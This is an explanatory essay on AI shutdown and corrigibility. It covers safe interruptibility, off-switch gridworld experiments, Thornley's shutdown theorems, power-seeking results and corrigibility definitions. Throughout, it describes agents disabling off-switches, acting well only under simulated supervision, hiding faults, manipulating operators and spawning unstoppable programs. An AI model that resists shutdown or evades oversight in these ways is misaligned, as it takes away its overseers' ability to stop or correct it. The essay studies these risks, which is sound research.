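- Better jobs, with an interruption half the time in state 2: at most 1 + (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 1.75

The last figure is a high estimate, since it assumes full reward from the third step on. An agent that takes the interruptions into account will therefore do the steady job in state 1, where the operator never interrupts. However long it trains, it stays 0.2 short of the best policy for the uninterrupted task, so it isn't safely interruptible.

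Whether a learner falls into this trap depends on a detail of its arithmetic. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from each action in each state. After every step they move one entry towards a target, where r is the reward just received and γ is the discount, here 0.5:

- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q-value in the next state)
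- Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q-value of the action that the agent actually takes next)

Suppose the table already holds the values for state 2 that are correct without interruptions. These are 2 for the paying job and 1 for the forced action, which pays nothing now and leads to a future worth 2, discounted by half. When the agent takes the better job in state 1, Q-learning moves that job's estimate towards 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 whether or not the operator steps in, because the forced action never enters the calculation. Sarsa moves the estimate towards 2 if nobody interrupts, but towards 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 if someone does. If the operator interrupts half the time, the target averages 1.75. This is below the 1.8 for staying put, and it falls further as the interruptions also lower the values in state 2.

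Q-learning is therefore safely interruptible without modification, but Sarsa needs one change. When an interruption overrides the agent, Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa updates its table with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. Their proofs for both algorithms require a finite set of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. The proofs also apply only in the limit of training, so they don't guarantee how a learner will behave after its first twenty interruptions.

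### The off-switch gridworld

Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) studied the question experimentally in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, using a set of small test environments, each a grid of at most ten cells by ten. One of them, the off-switch environment, is again set in a warehouse. Despite its name, it tests temporary interruption, because the agent starts afresh in the next episode. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. Its path runs down a narrow corridor with an interruption tile, which has a 50 per cent chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends at step 100. The agent can take a detour to a button that disables the tile.

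*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this grid, gives the scores for both routes. An agent that ignores the button and isn't frozen takes 8 steps and scores 42, while the detour takes 12 steps and scores 38. A frozen agent scores −100, so ignoring the button averages (42 − 100) / 2 = −29. The detour therefore raises the average score by 67 points for an agent that counts interruptions, but lowers it by 4 points for one that doesn't.

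Leike and colleagues measured safety with a second score, hidden from the agent, that counts only uninterrupted episodes. The agent scores 42 on this measure if it doesn't press the button and 38 if it does, so pressing it is the wrong choice. They acknowledge that the measure is imperfect and could fail if the agent knew in advance whether it would be interrupted.

They trained two algorithms for a million steps each, from 20 random starting points, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly towards actions that bring more reward, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an extension of the Atari-playing DQN and therefore based on Q-learning, ignored it, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicted. But Rainbow did so only after a small change to the code. When the tile overrode its move, the program had to record the action the agent actually took ("up"),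 not the one it had proposed ("left"). Otherwise, Rainbow would have treated the interruption as part of its environment and learned that moving left from that tile often gets an agent nowhere.

Leike and colleagues attributed the contrast to the difference between on-policy algorithms, which learn the value of the policy they are following, and off-policy ones, which can learn about a better policy than the one they follow. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that this explanation was wrong. Langlois and Everitt ran four algorithms in the same environment for 100 million steps. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, which makes the same repair as Safe Sarsa, left the switch alone. Ordinary Sarsa disabled it, as did an evolution strategy, a method that tries many variants of a policy and favours those with the highest total reward. Virtual Sarsa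 is on-policy, yet it behaved like Q-learning. The behaviour depends on whether the algorithm's calculation assumes that the agent will carry out its own future choices or that someone may override them. However, some runs of Virtual Sarsa wavered between the two strategies, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate.

An algorithm that ignores interruptions can also ignore harmful changes to its actions. In another of the 2017 environments, an agent heading for gold can drink a flask of whisky for 5 extra points, after which most of its moves are random. In Langlois and Everitt's tests, the two algorithms that left the off-switch alone drank the whisky, and the two that avoided the whisky disabled the switch. Whisky and interruptions both replace the agent's chosen actions with others, and each algorithm either accounted for both kinds of replacement or ignored both. To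 get the right behaviour in both cases, a designer must decide beforehand which kind the learner should treat as part of the world.

Trial and error can produce behaviour that looks like deceit. Langlois and Everitt built a task in which a supervisor simulates the agent before letting it act, and stops it if the simulated agent exploits a flaw in the reward. In all 100 runs, the evolution strategy arrived at a policy that behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw when it acts for real. The agent had no model of a supervisor and its whole environment had three states, though people would suspect a language model that did the same of recognising the test.

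### Learned and reasoned avoidance

A2C learned to press the button because it earned more reward in episodes where it had crossed the button. If nobody had ever interrupted it, the detour would have lowered its reward by 4 points with no benefit, and training would have steered it away. This kind of avoidance requires a history of interruptions and a process that keeps learning after each one.

An agent that can reason about its situation needs no such record. If the hospital's ordering system reads in a memo that the pharmacist will turn off the server on Tuesday, it can act on Monday to prevent this, even though nobody has ever switched it off before. Reasoning ahead is the only way the system itself could avoid a permanent shutdown, since it won't be running afterwards to learn from the experience. Language models can read the rules of a gridworld, so an agent built on one could in principle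 go to the button in its first episode. Both *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications* and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) use the old environments to test such agents.

MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) welcomed Orseau and Armstrong's work as a new approach to corrigibility, and Arbital calls it pioneering. Their method controls what a learner learns from past interruptions. It can't prevent a system from drawing a conclusion from a memo before the first interruption.

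One of their theorems seems to reach further, to an ideal agent that nobody could build. This agent works through a list of all possible deterministic computable worlds and plans with the first one that fits its observations. With small changes, it is also safely interruptible, at least on average over time. Orseau and Armstrong offer it as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down. But the result depends on treating the interruption as part of the agent. The worlds on its list don't contain the interruption, so the agent plans as though it will carry out whatever it chooses. As Leike and colleagues point out in connection with the whisky, reinforcement learning usually assumes a strict separation between agent and environment, but a real agent is a program on a computer that is part of the world. A system with strategic awareness has both that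 computer and the interruption switch in its world-model, so it would treat "nobody will ever interrupt me again" as a prediction and the memo as evidence against it.

Operators would also sometimes want a system to prepare for an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong imagine an agent that someone interrupts at two o'clock every morning, or with advance notice, and that should first put its current tasks in order so that the pause does little harm. To do that, the agent has to take the interruption into account, which safe interruptibility trains it not to do. They thought this case might need "a completely different solution".

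## The argument that an aware system will avoid shutdown

An agent that takes an interruption into account can tidy up before it comes, but it can also keep it from coming. The argument that a strategically aware system will protect itself from shutdown has five premises:

1. The system chooses actions by their expected consequences for its goals.
2. It achieves most goals better if it keeps running.
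3. It knows this.
4. Some of its available actions affect whether anyone stops it.
5. Nothing in its goals outweighs what it would gain by staying on.

If all five premises are true of a system, it will act to keep itself running. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the central idea: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Deep Blue satisfied premise 1 but not premises 3 and 4. Strategic awareness makes premise 3 possible. Planning across domains makes premise 4 much more likely, because there are many indirect ways to influence a shutdown.

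### The same button with and without awareness

Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of utility per step for 100 steps. After step 10, an operator presses a shutdown button with probability 0.5. If that happens, the agent earns nothing more. At the start, the agent can give up 5 units to disable the button.

| Agent | Expected total if it leaves the button | Expected total if it disables the button | Choice |
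|---|---|---|---|
| Its model omits the button | 100 | 100 − 5 = 95 | Leaves it |
| Its model includes the button | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55 | 100 − 5 = 95 | Disables it |

Both agents have the same utility function and face the same button. The unaware agent will average 55 units, but it can't foresee the loss, so it expects disabling the button to waste 5 units.

The aware agent's choice depends on the numbers. It would lose 90 units if the button were pressed, so it gains by giving up 5 units to prevent a press if the probability of one is above 5/90, or about 5.6 per cent. If the operator could press the button only after step 95, the expected loss would be 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 units, which is less than 5, so the agent would leave the button alone. It would also leave the button alone if its utility function deducted more than 40 units for tampering, because the value of disabling the button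 would then fall below 55. Premise 5 excludes a deduction of that size.

### From a preference to an action

People often state premise 1 in terms of expected utility, but Thornley, a philosopher who was then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, gets from preferences to actions with weaker assumptions. His agent has three options. It can leave the shutdown button alone, in which case it expects a press with probability g. It can try to prevent the press, which lowers the probability to f, or try to cause it, which raises the probability to h. The choice has no other effects, so tampering costs nothing. The agent meets six conditions:

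- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, and uses its predictions of what it would do next to choose what to do now.
- It has no objection to tampering as such. It is indifferent between two courses of events that differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the button.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind a shift of probability from one to the other.
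- Its preferences are transitive: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers one prospect to another exactly when it would prefer better odds of getting the first instead of the second.

According to Thornley's First Theorem, such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button press if it prefers the button to stay unpressed, and to cause the press if it prefers to shut down. Since the agent doesn't care about tampering as such, its three options are gambles between the same two prospects, continuing to run and shutting down, and differ only in their odds. The agent therefore takes the option with the best odds of the prospect it prefers. Even a slight preference is enough, because the agent loses nothing by tampering.

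An agent that tries to get its shutdown button pressed is also a problem for its operators. Suppose the agent in the example lost 1 unit per step after step 10. It would have 10 − 90 = −80 units if it ran to the end and 10 if it were shut down, so it would press the button itself or get the operator to do it. A system that quits whenever its prospects look poor isn't much use, and one that misbehaves in order to get switched off could be dangerous. Thornley therefore wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

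Some philosophers doubt that premise 1 describes AI systems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) cites Adam Bales for challenges to representing artificial agents as maximisers of goals. Thornley's theorem partly answers this doubt, because an agent can meet his six conditions without maximising expected utility, or even having a preference or exact indifference between every pair of prospects. But the conditions still describe an agent that chooses fairly consistently. A language model that protects its process under one wording of a task and ends it under another may have no stable preference to which the theorem applies. It could still resist shutdown, but anyone who wanted to predict this would have to observe the model's behaviour rather than rely on the argument.

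### Counting the goals that favour running

Premise 2 is a case of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called instrumental convergence, the idea that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means, such as self-preservation and resources, because these would help them achieve a wide range of final goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that such arguments need an account of what it is to promote a goal. In the 100-step example, more steps mean more units, but it is harder to say how much an extra hour of running promotes a goal such as "be a considerate assistant".

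In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) used Markov decision processes to make the idea of "most goals" precise. These models list the possible states of an environment, the actions available to the agent in each state, and the probability of each next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They asked for how many reward functions a given action would be optimal.

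Turner and colleagues' method relies on symmetry. Suppose an agent maximises its long-run average reward, and one action leads to permanent shutdown while another lets it choose one of three states to remain in. If a reward function makes shutdown the best of the four states, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any other state gives a new function under which the agent does best by staying on. There are three possible swaps, so each reward function that favours shutdown has three counterparts that favour running. They prove that such symmetries exist in many environments where someone can shut the agent down or destroy it, and that most reward functions there make it optimal to keep options open.

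They define an agent's power as its average ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor of γ per step. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front turns a total into an average per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

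This result applies only to optimal policies, which no complex AI system has. Turner and Tadepalli removed the restriction in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They showed that the tendency extends to a wide range of decision procedures, as long as changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the procedure from one outcome to another. But the share of reward functions that favour staying on is not the probability that a trained system will avoid shutdown, because developers don't choose goals at random. Even if 99 per cent of all conceivable goals favoured staying on, training might reliably produce one of the remaining 1 per cent.

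### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, DeepMind researchers Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider all the goals that would have produced the behaviour an agent learned in training, which they call the training-compatible goal set. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the training equally well. When the experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

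Krakovna and Kramar then place a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Neither the shutdown state nor any state it could reach by carrying on occurred in training. The agent collects the reward for shutting down only once, but it can return repeatedly to some of the other states. Suppose its goal gives a reward of 6 for shutting down and 2 for each visit to one of these other states, and that all the visits together are worth 2.5 times a single visit after discounting. Carrying on is then worth 2 × 2.5 = 5, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, carrying on is worth 6 × 2.5 = 15 and shutting down only 2, so the agent carries on. Both goals fit the training equally well because neither state occurred in it.

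If the agent can revisit n states often enough, each goal that leads it to shut down has n counterparts that lead it to carry on. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90 per cent if n is 9. A more patient agent gives more weight to later visits, so more states qualify and the minimum share rises.

Krakovna and Kramar simplify the problem by assuming that the agent learns a goal during training, drawn at random from the training-compatible set. They also assume finitely many states and actions, no negative rewards, a patient agent, and a new situation that leads to no state the agent met in training. The assumption about rewards excludes agents that would lose reward by continuing to run, such as the one that pressed its own button to avoid losing 90 units.

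Thorstad disputes the random-draw assumption. He imagines a person who finds an unattended albino snake and could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children or walk away. Nobody would put the chance of walking away at one in four just because there are three other options. The person has learned that stealing is wrong and applies that lesson to a kind of snake they have never seen. Thorstad argues that current AI systems also learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and that a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests may honour one in a new setting.

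This seems right as a criticism of the figure n/(n + 1), which depends on treating all training-compatible goals as equally likely. It doesn't establish that the lesson about shutdown will carry over. The CoinRun agent had also learned a general feature of its levels, but the wrong one. Thorstad accepts that models make mistakes outside their training and that current training may include little experience of shutdown requests, though he says the theorem doesn't support that worry. Researchers have to test actual systems to find out whether they generalise from "stop when the user asks" to "don't interfere with being stopped".

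### Random desires and the off-switch

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has desires drawn at random from the space of all possible desires, but he still doubts most of Bostrom's list. He assumes that Sia is no more likely to favor one outcome than another, and that how much she likes one gives no information about how much she likes the rest. If she faces a single choice between two acts, she is then as likely to prefer one as the other, whatever the acts are. She would therefore be as likely to choose shutdown as to stay on if she had no further decisions to make.

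This differs from the previous results partly because Gallow describes outcomes in more detail. He says Turner and colleagues start from what he calls "small world" decisions, in which different acts can lead to the same outcome. In his "grand world" decisions, the outcome includes the act that produced it. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi might prefer not to take time off to repurpose humanity's atoms, even if doing so would give it more computing power later. Similarly, an agent might care how it came to still be running.

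The odds change if Sia will have more choices later. Suppose she can shut down now or stay on and choose freely among nine further outcomes. She will shut down only if she prefers that to all nine. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be her favourite, she has a one in ten chance of shutting down, as Krakovna and Kramar's theorem would suggest with nine revisitable states. Gallow finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later and towards acts that leave less to chance.

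Gallow warns that a bias towards having more choices isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives roulette, she faces the same choice again. Random desires will usually favour roulette because it can lead to more choices, while the safe option leads to none. In the standard shutdown case, though, a system has further choices if it stays on and none if it is shut down. Under Gallow's analysis, Premise 2 therefore still holds as a tendency in decisions where staying on opens up many options.

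*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also takes a middle position. It finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but notes that in many situations no relevant notion of power would rank the agent's options, and in those cases the claim doesn't help predict what the agent will do.

Premise 2 also has a less ambitious defence. Developers build agents to do jobs, and few jobs go better if the agent is shut down partway through. The hospital's ordering system has to be running to order medicines, regardless of what a randomly chosen goal would favour. This defence depends on the agent having learned a goal close to its job. But it isn't clear that developers could give the agent such a goal without also giving it some regard for what they want, which matters for premise 5.

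### Agents that are rarely neutral

Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that it is hard to make an agent both useful and indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed. He imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts. Its run may be short or long, and it may discover between 0 and 5 facts in either case. To do its job, it must prefer discovering more facts to fewer in runs of the same length.

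Suppose the agent is neutral between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2. It prefers a short run with 4 facts to a short run with 3, so it must also prefer the short run with 4 to the long run with 2. If the agent is neutral about one pair, it therefore can't be neutral about the neighbouring pairs. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, the agent can be neutral about at most 6. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference about how long it runs, which by the First Theorem gives it a reason to tamper.

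The theorem assumes transitive preferences that don't depend on which other options are available. It also assumes completeness, meaning that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley's own proposed remedy is to train agents with incomplete preferences.

### Keeping the same goals

Operators may shut a system down to change its goals, which gives an agent like the reprogrammed broom another reason to resist. Gallow thinks "desire preservation" is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Suppose an agent, Sia, can either keep her present desires and later choose between prizes a and b, or change her desires so that she will choose a. She could then keep her desires and get a, keep them and get b, or change them and get a. If each of these three outcomes is equally likely to be her current favourite, she will keep her desires two times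 in three.

Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. On their account, an agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the means to a goal it has. An agent that has given up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing in this way.

The prediction could hold even if this is correct about rationality. The agent in premise 1 scores possible futures with its current utility function, so it will usually avoid the change, whether or not rationality requires it to. The case for avoiding shutdown also doesn't rely on goal preservation, since the agent in the 100-step example would lose 90 units if someone switched it off, even with its goals intact.

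### Knowledge, opportunity and cost

Premises 3 and 4 are about what a system can do, and philosophers have disputed them less. Thornley gives MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, as an example of a system that satisfies neither. An agent with a web browser, a text channel to people and permission to run code has more opportunities to avoid shutdown. Thornley lists making promises or threats among them.

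An agent with an opportunity to avoid shutdown won't necessarily take it. Gallow distinguishes between what would be valuable to have and what it would be rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take and he might well fail. Similarly, an agent may do better with its off-switch disabled but still decide that trying to disable it would take too much sacrifice or be too risky. Some people reply that a superintelligent agent would have to sacrifice little. Gallow answers that a sacrifice is something the agent doesn't want to make, so this reply assumes something about its desires.

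Thornley's Third Theorem is about how much an agent would sacrifice to influence whether it is shut down. He supposes that the fact-finding agent is patient enough to prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 facts today, and that it doesn't care whether it shuts down straight after today's work or after an idle day tomorrow. The agent would then give up all 50 of today's facts and work only on keeping the shutdown button unpressed, if this let it discover 101 facts tomorrow before shutting down.

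In general, an agent with complete and transitive preferences will sometimes accept a loss now to prevent or cause a later press of the shutdown button, if it is patient at all. The more patient the agent, the bigger the loss it will accept. Training an agent to be impatient would reduce the problem, but impatient agents are bad at long tasks. Thornley says the key question for this approach is whether people can ensure that tampering always requires a bigger loss than the agent would accept. Separate circuits, restricted permissions and monitoring help by increasing that loss or the chance that tampering fails. The theorem establishes that a patient agent will accept some loss to affect the button, but not that it will accept a loss as large as the one its operators have attached to tampering.

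### What else the agent cares about

Thorstad's main objection to the informal argument is to premise 5, on the grounds that self-preservation could help with most goals without helping with most sets of goals. Even if an AI system maximises something, it may have many goals, and staying on might help with one while harming another. The hospital system may want both to keep the shelves full and to follow the pharmacist's instructions. To predict what it will do if she tells it to stop, one would have to know how much weight it gives each goal.

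In the 100-step example, an agent that deducts 45 units for disobediently disabling the button leaves it alone. If the same agent gets a 1,000-step job with the same button and odds, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 10 = 505. Disabling it is worth 995 before the deduction and 950 after, so the agent disables it. A fixed aversion to disobedience can therefore become too weak as jobs get larger.

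Thornley raises this problem of strength and adds a problem of scope. Suppose developers train an agent by giving it less reward whenever it blocks a person's way to the shutdown button, until it reliably stands aside. The agent may have learned an aversion to any interference with the button, or only to blocking people's way. There are many other ways to interfere, such as misleading the operator, recruiting another agent or building a decoy button. Developers can train against each one they think of, but Thornley says nobody understands these systems well enough to know whether the agent has learned the general aversion or a list of special cases.

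Thorstad also argues that a request can change what an agent prefers. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog wants to eat it, but would rather drop it if Thorstad says to. He thinks Thornley's First Theorem covers only the preferences an agent has when nobody has asked it to shut down. After a request, an agent might expect worse results from carrying on, because the request is evidence that something is wrong. It might also simply care about respecting people's wishes. Thornley's theorem requires the agent to be indifferent between tampering and not tampering, but it would then no longer be indifferent, because tampering after a request means defying someone.

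This is a good reason to doubt that the theorem describes every capable agent, but in Thorstad's version the request comes before the agent decides about the button. The agent in the 100-step example acts at the start, before anyone has asked for anything. Similarly, the dog might drop the thing on command and still learn to eat it behind a hedge, where nobody gives the command. An agent whose preference changes only on request has no reason to avoid making the request less likely, for instance by sending the pharmacist a flattering report. Thorstad's own statement of the problem also requires that agents don't try to prevent requests, so the agent must care about what people would ask for if they were well informed, as well as what they have asked for.

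Thorstad could reply that it isn't strange to expect such care from systems that people train to be helpful. He accepts Thornley's claim that it is hard to create agents that always do what people want, but he thinks such agents are very different from ones that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him.

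### An incentive and a catastrophe

The claim that a capable, aware agent will often have some incentive to avoid shutdown is different from the claim that it will resist shutdown even when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Thorstad focuses mainly on the claim about catastrophe, because people use it to answer the objection that humans could simply switch off a dangerous AI system.

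The theorems support the claim about incentives under their stated assumptions, but none of them includes people whom the agent could harm. Thornley's agent tampers with the shutdown button because it prefers, even slightly, to keep running, or because it is patient enough to sacrifice something now to do so. Turner and colleagues count reward functions over abstract states, and Krakovna and Kramar's new situation is one that the agent hasn't met before. Thorstad notes that Krakovna and Kramar don't argue that such situations are common or involve catastrophic behaviour.

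Inferring catastrophe from the incentive to avoid shutdown requires a further assumption about the agent's goals. A catastrophe would thwart many goals. A system that orders medicines to keep patients well has nothing to gain from a world without patients, though one that only aims to keep the shelves full might achieve its goal without them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states, which may seek power without destroying all their competitors because they may care at least modestly about people elsewhere. An AI system with similar concern might resist shutdown in ordinary circumstances but allow it when human survival is at stake.

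High stakes can also increase the incentive. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that results about power-seeking are more likely to predict behaviour if agents have opportunities to gain absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with such an opportunity would lose much more than 90 units from a shutdown, and a modest concern for people might not outweigh that loss. The strength of concern required depends on the agent's goals and options, and the theorems don't quantify it.

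An operator has reason to worry even if only the weaker conclusion is true. If the hospital's system orders the wrong drug and hides the evidence to avoid a shutdown, patients may die even though humanity as a whole is not threatened.

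## What corrigibility requires

A hospital system that hides a wrong order may never disobey its shutdown button, because the pharmacist never learns of a reason to press it. Soares and colleagues therefore asked for more than a system that respects its button. In their 2015 paper, a corrigible agent has to meet four requirements:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
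2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least reports the damage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it changes itself or creates other systems.

### Four ways to fail

A system can fail any one of these requirements while meeting the other three. Suppose the pharmacist tells the ordering system to stop, and it replies that it will carry on until Friday. It has hidden nothing. The power switch in the basement still works, the system would report any fault in it, and every program the system has started would stop too. The pharmacist can still use the switch, but the system hasn't tolerated her attempt to stop it. Open refusal is probably the easiest of the four failures to deal with, because she knows about it at once.

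Corrigibility requires that a system not manipulate its operator's decision about whether to shut it down. A system that always stops when asked could still prevent the request by hiding problems, for example by leaving a recalled drug out of a weekly summary. Soares and colleagues observed that most utility functions would give an agent some incentive to manipulate or deceive its programmers. The requirement also rules out exaggerating a fault to get switched off.

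Suppose a builder accidentally cuts the cable between the button and the server, and the system notices but does nothing. It didn't cut the cable, it would answer truthfully if asked, and it would stop if the pharmacist told it to by email. But the button won't work the next time she presses it. A system that merely doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down will fail in this way, since it gains nothing from repairing the cable. This is a drawback of utility indifference, a method of designing an agent's preferences so that it has no stake in whether someone presses the button.

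In the last failure, the system writes a small program that reorders insulin every night, and runs it on a rented server without a stop button. When the pharmacist shuts down the main system, the insulin keeps arriving. A single system can fail in a similar way if it rewrites its own code to run faster and drops the routine that checks for a stop signal.

*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI that MIRI's researchers imagined, with two utility functions and a shutdown button. The AI starts with a utility function that makes it follow the user's instructions. Pressing the button switches it to the other, which makes it shut down with as few further side effects as possible. The researchers wanted the AI to preserve the code for the switch, even if it could edit that code,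 and to install the same button on any robots it built.

An agent can avoid resistance and deceit by doing nothing, but it needs a reason to make the effort of mending a cable or adding a button to a new program. That reason can also be too strong. Suppose the pharmacist decides to replace the old button and a technician comes to remove it. If the agent cares too much about keeping the button working, it might try to stop him, defending a safety measure against the people it is meant to serve. The operator's own changes must take priority over repair, but the four requirements are not ranked.

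### Narrower definitions

Soares and colleagues used a narrower list in their mathematical analysis of the shutdown button. They wanted a utility function that makes the agent shut down when someone presses the button, gives it no incentive to prevent a press or to cause one, makes it build only agents that behave the same way, and otherwise lets it pursue its normal goal. Papers that credit them with five requirements, such as Nayebi's, refer to this list.

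Thornley keeps most of this list in his three conditions (the agent must obey the shutdown button, not influence whether it is pressed, and otherwise work competently), but he leaves out the requirement about other agents that the system builds. Thorstad starts from Thornley's version and makes three changes. He replaces the button with a shutdown request in any form. He applies the conditions only in stated circumstances, because different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different situations. He also drops the requirement that the agent avoid causing its own shutdown.

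| Does the definition require the agent to... | Soares and colleagues' four requirements | Thornley | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop when told? | Yes, and to accept changes to itself | Yes, when someone presses a button | Yes, on request, in stated circumstances |
| avoid preventing the order? | Yes | Yes | Yes, in stated circumstances |
| avoid causing the order? | Only by deceit or manipulation | Yes | No |
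| be honest about other matters? | Yes | No | No |
| repair broken safety measures? | Yes, or report them | No | No |
| keep the systems it builds correctable? | Yes | No | No |
| be good at its job? | Not on this list | Yes | Yes |

Thorstad asks about existential catastrophe, so a system could meet his conditions in the circumstances he has in mind and still ignore every order to stop giving a patient the wrong drug. His conditions are therefore a poor standard for a hospital. The circumstances are part of the standard for judging the system, not a rule for the system to apply. A system would fail if it checked whether it was about to cause a catastrophe, wrongly concluded that it wasn't, and ignored the request to stop.

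Thornley holds that an agent must never encourage its own shutdown, whereas Thorstad doesn't assume that doing so is undesirable if the agent's actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

If the ordering system discovers that it has been misreading doses by a factor of ten, the pharmacist would surely want it to tell her and recommend that she turn it off, but Thornley's wording seems to forbid the recommendation. Without some ban on causing shutdown, however, a system whose goal is to be shut down could order a hundred crates of the wrong drug because this is the quickest way to get her to press the button. The older requirement of honesty handles both cases better than a rule about causing shutdown. The system should report a real fault whether or not the report leads to a shutdown, and it shouldn't create or invent one.

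### Obedient, interruptible, shutdownable, well-intentioned

Corrigibility differs from obedience, though people often use "corrigible" to mean obedient. The host of Doom Debates, a show about AI risk, introduced a debate on corrigibility by asking about a superintelligence that "stays obedient to new instructions from humans". An obedient system might ignore the cut cable because nobody has given it instructions about cables. It might also carry out every instruction while influencing which instructions it receives. A system can also refuse a task and still meet the 2015 requirements. If the pharmacist asks for a lethal quantity of a drug, the system could openly decline to order the drug, then let her switch the system off or change it.

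A safely interruptible robot, in Orseau and Armstrong's sense, doesn't learn to avoid interruptions, but it has no reason to keep its operator informed or its stop button working. A shutdownable system stops when told to and doesn't try to influence whether the order comes. It could still resist other kinds of correction, for example by corrupting the file used to change its goals.

Good intentions are the hardest property to separate from corrigibility. A system that cares about patients might lock the pharmacist out if it became convinced she was about to harm them, and in some cases it would be right. But a system with slightly wrong values or a false belief about a drug could be just as convinced. Operators want corrigibility because they can't reliably tell these systems apart from the outside. If they could verify that a system's values and judgement were good enough, they would need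 a button much less.

### One disposition or a list

A designer who wrote a separate rule for each failure, one about cables and another about rented servers, would probably never finish. Yudkowsky hoped for something simpler, and on Arbital he described an agent that reasons as though it is incomplete and people outside it are trying to complete it. It suspects that its design contains errors and thinks it good that they be corrected. If it calculates that some drastic action would be extremely valuable, it considers that the calculation may be wrong and asks the people first. An agent like this would report the cut cable without a rule about cables, because it would expect its operators to need the button.

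Yudkowsky called the task of building a corrigible agent the "hard problem of corrigibility", and he considers it very hard because correction runs against goal-directed reasoning. A capable planner is good at getting past obstacles, such as a closed road, a missing password or a supplier who doesn't answer the phone. A person who wants to stop the plan is another obstacle to the goal. The designer wants the planner to make an exception for this one, including in situations that neither of them has seen before. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* compares this to taking a system that has learned the general principles of arithmetic and training it to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222, even though the rest of what it knows implies 444.

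The comparison is a good one if systems first learn a general skill of overcoming obstacles and later learn deference as a special case, but it is less apt if they learn both together. People grow up learning both to get things done and that they shouldn't get around some objections, and the two lessons don't seem to conflict the way 555 conflicts with addition. Yudkowsky can reply that people also get around objections when the stakes are high enough, and that a far more capable system would find more ways to do it.

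MIRI's failed attempts to write a suitable utility function give his view some support, though they covered only a few designs. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a LessWrong post about the reasoning behind Yudkowsky and Soares's book, suggests that the book should have admitted that its confidence is "pretty weird" and explained that this confidence draws on technical intuitions from MIRI's research. The post adds that readers don't need to be as confident as MIRI to conclude that building superintelligence now would be reckless. That may be so, but intuitions that outsiders can't examine should have little influence on their answer to the narrower question of whether corrigibility is unnatural for a capable planner.

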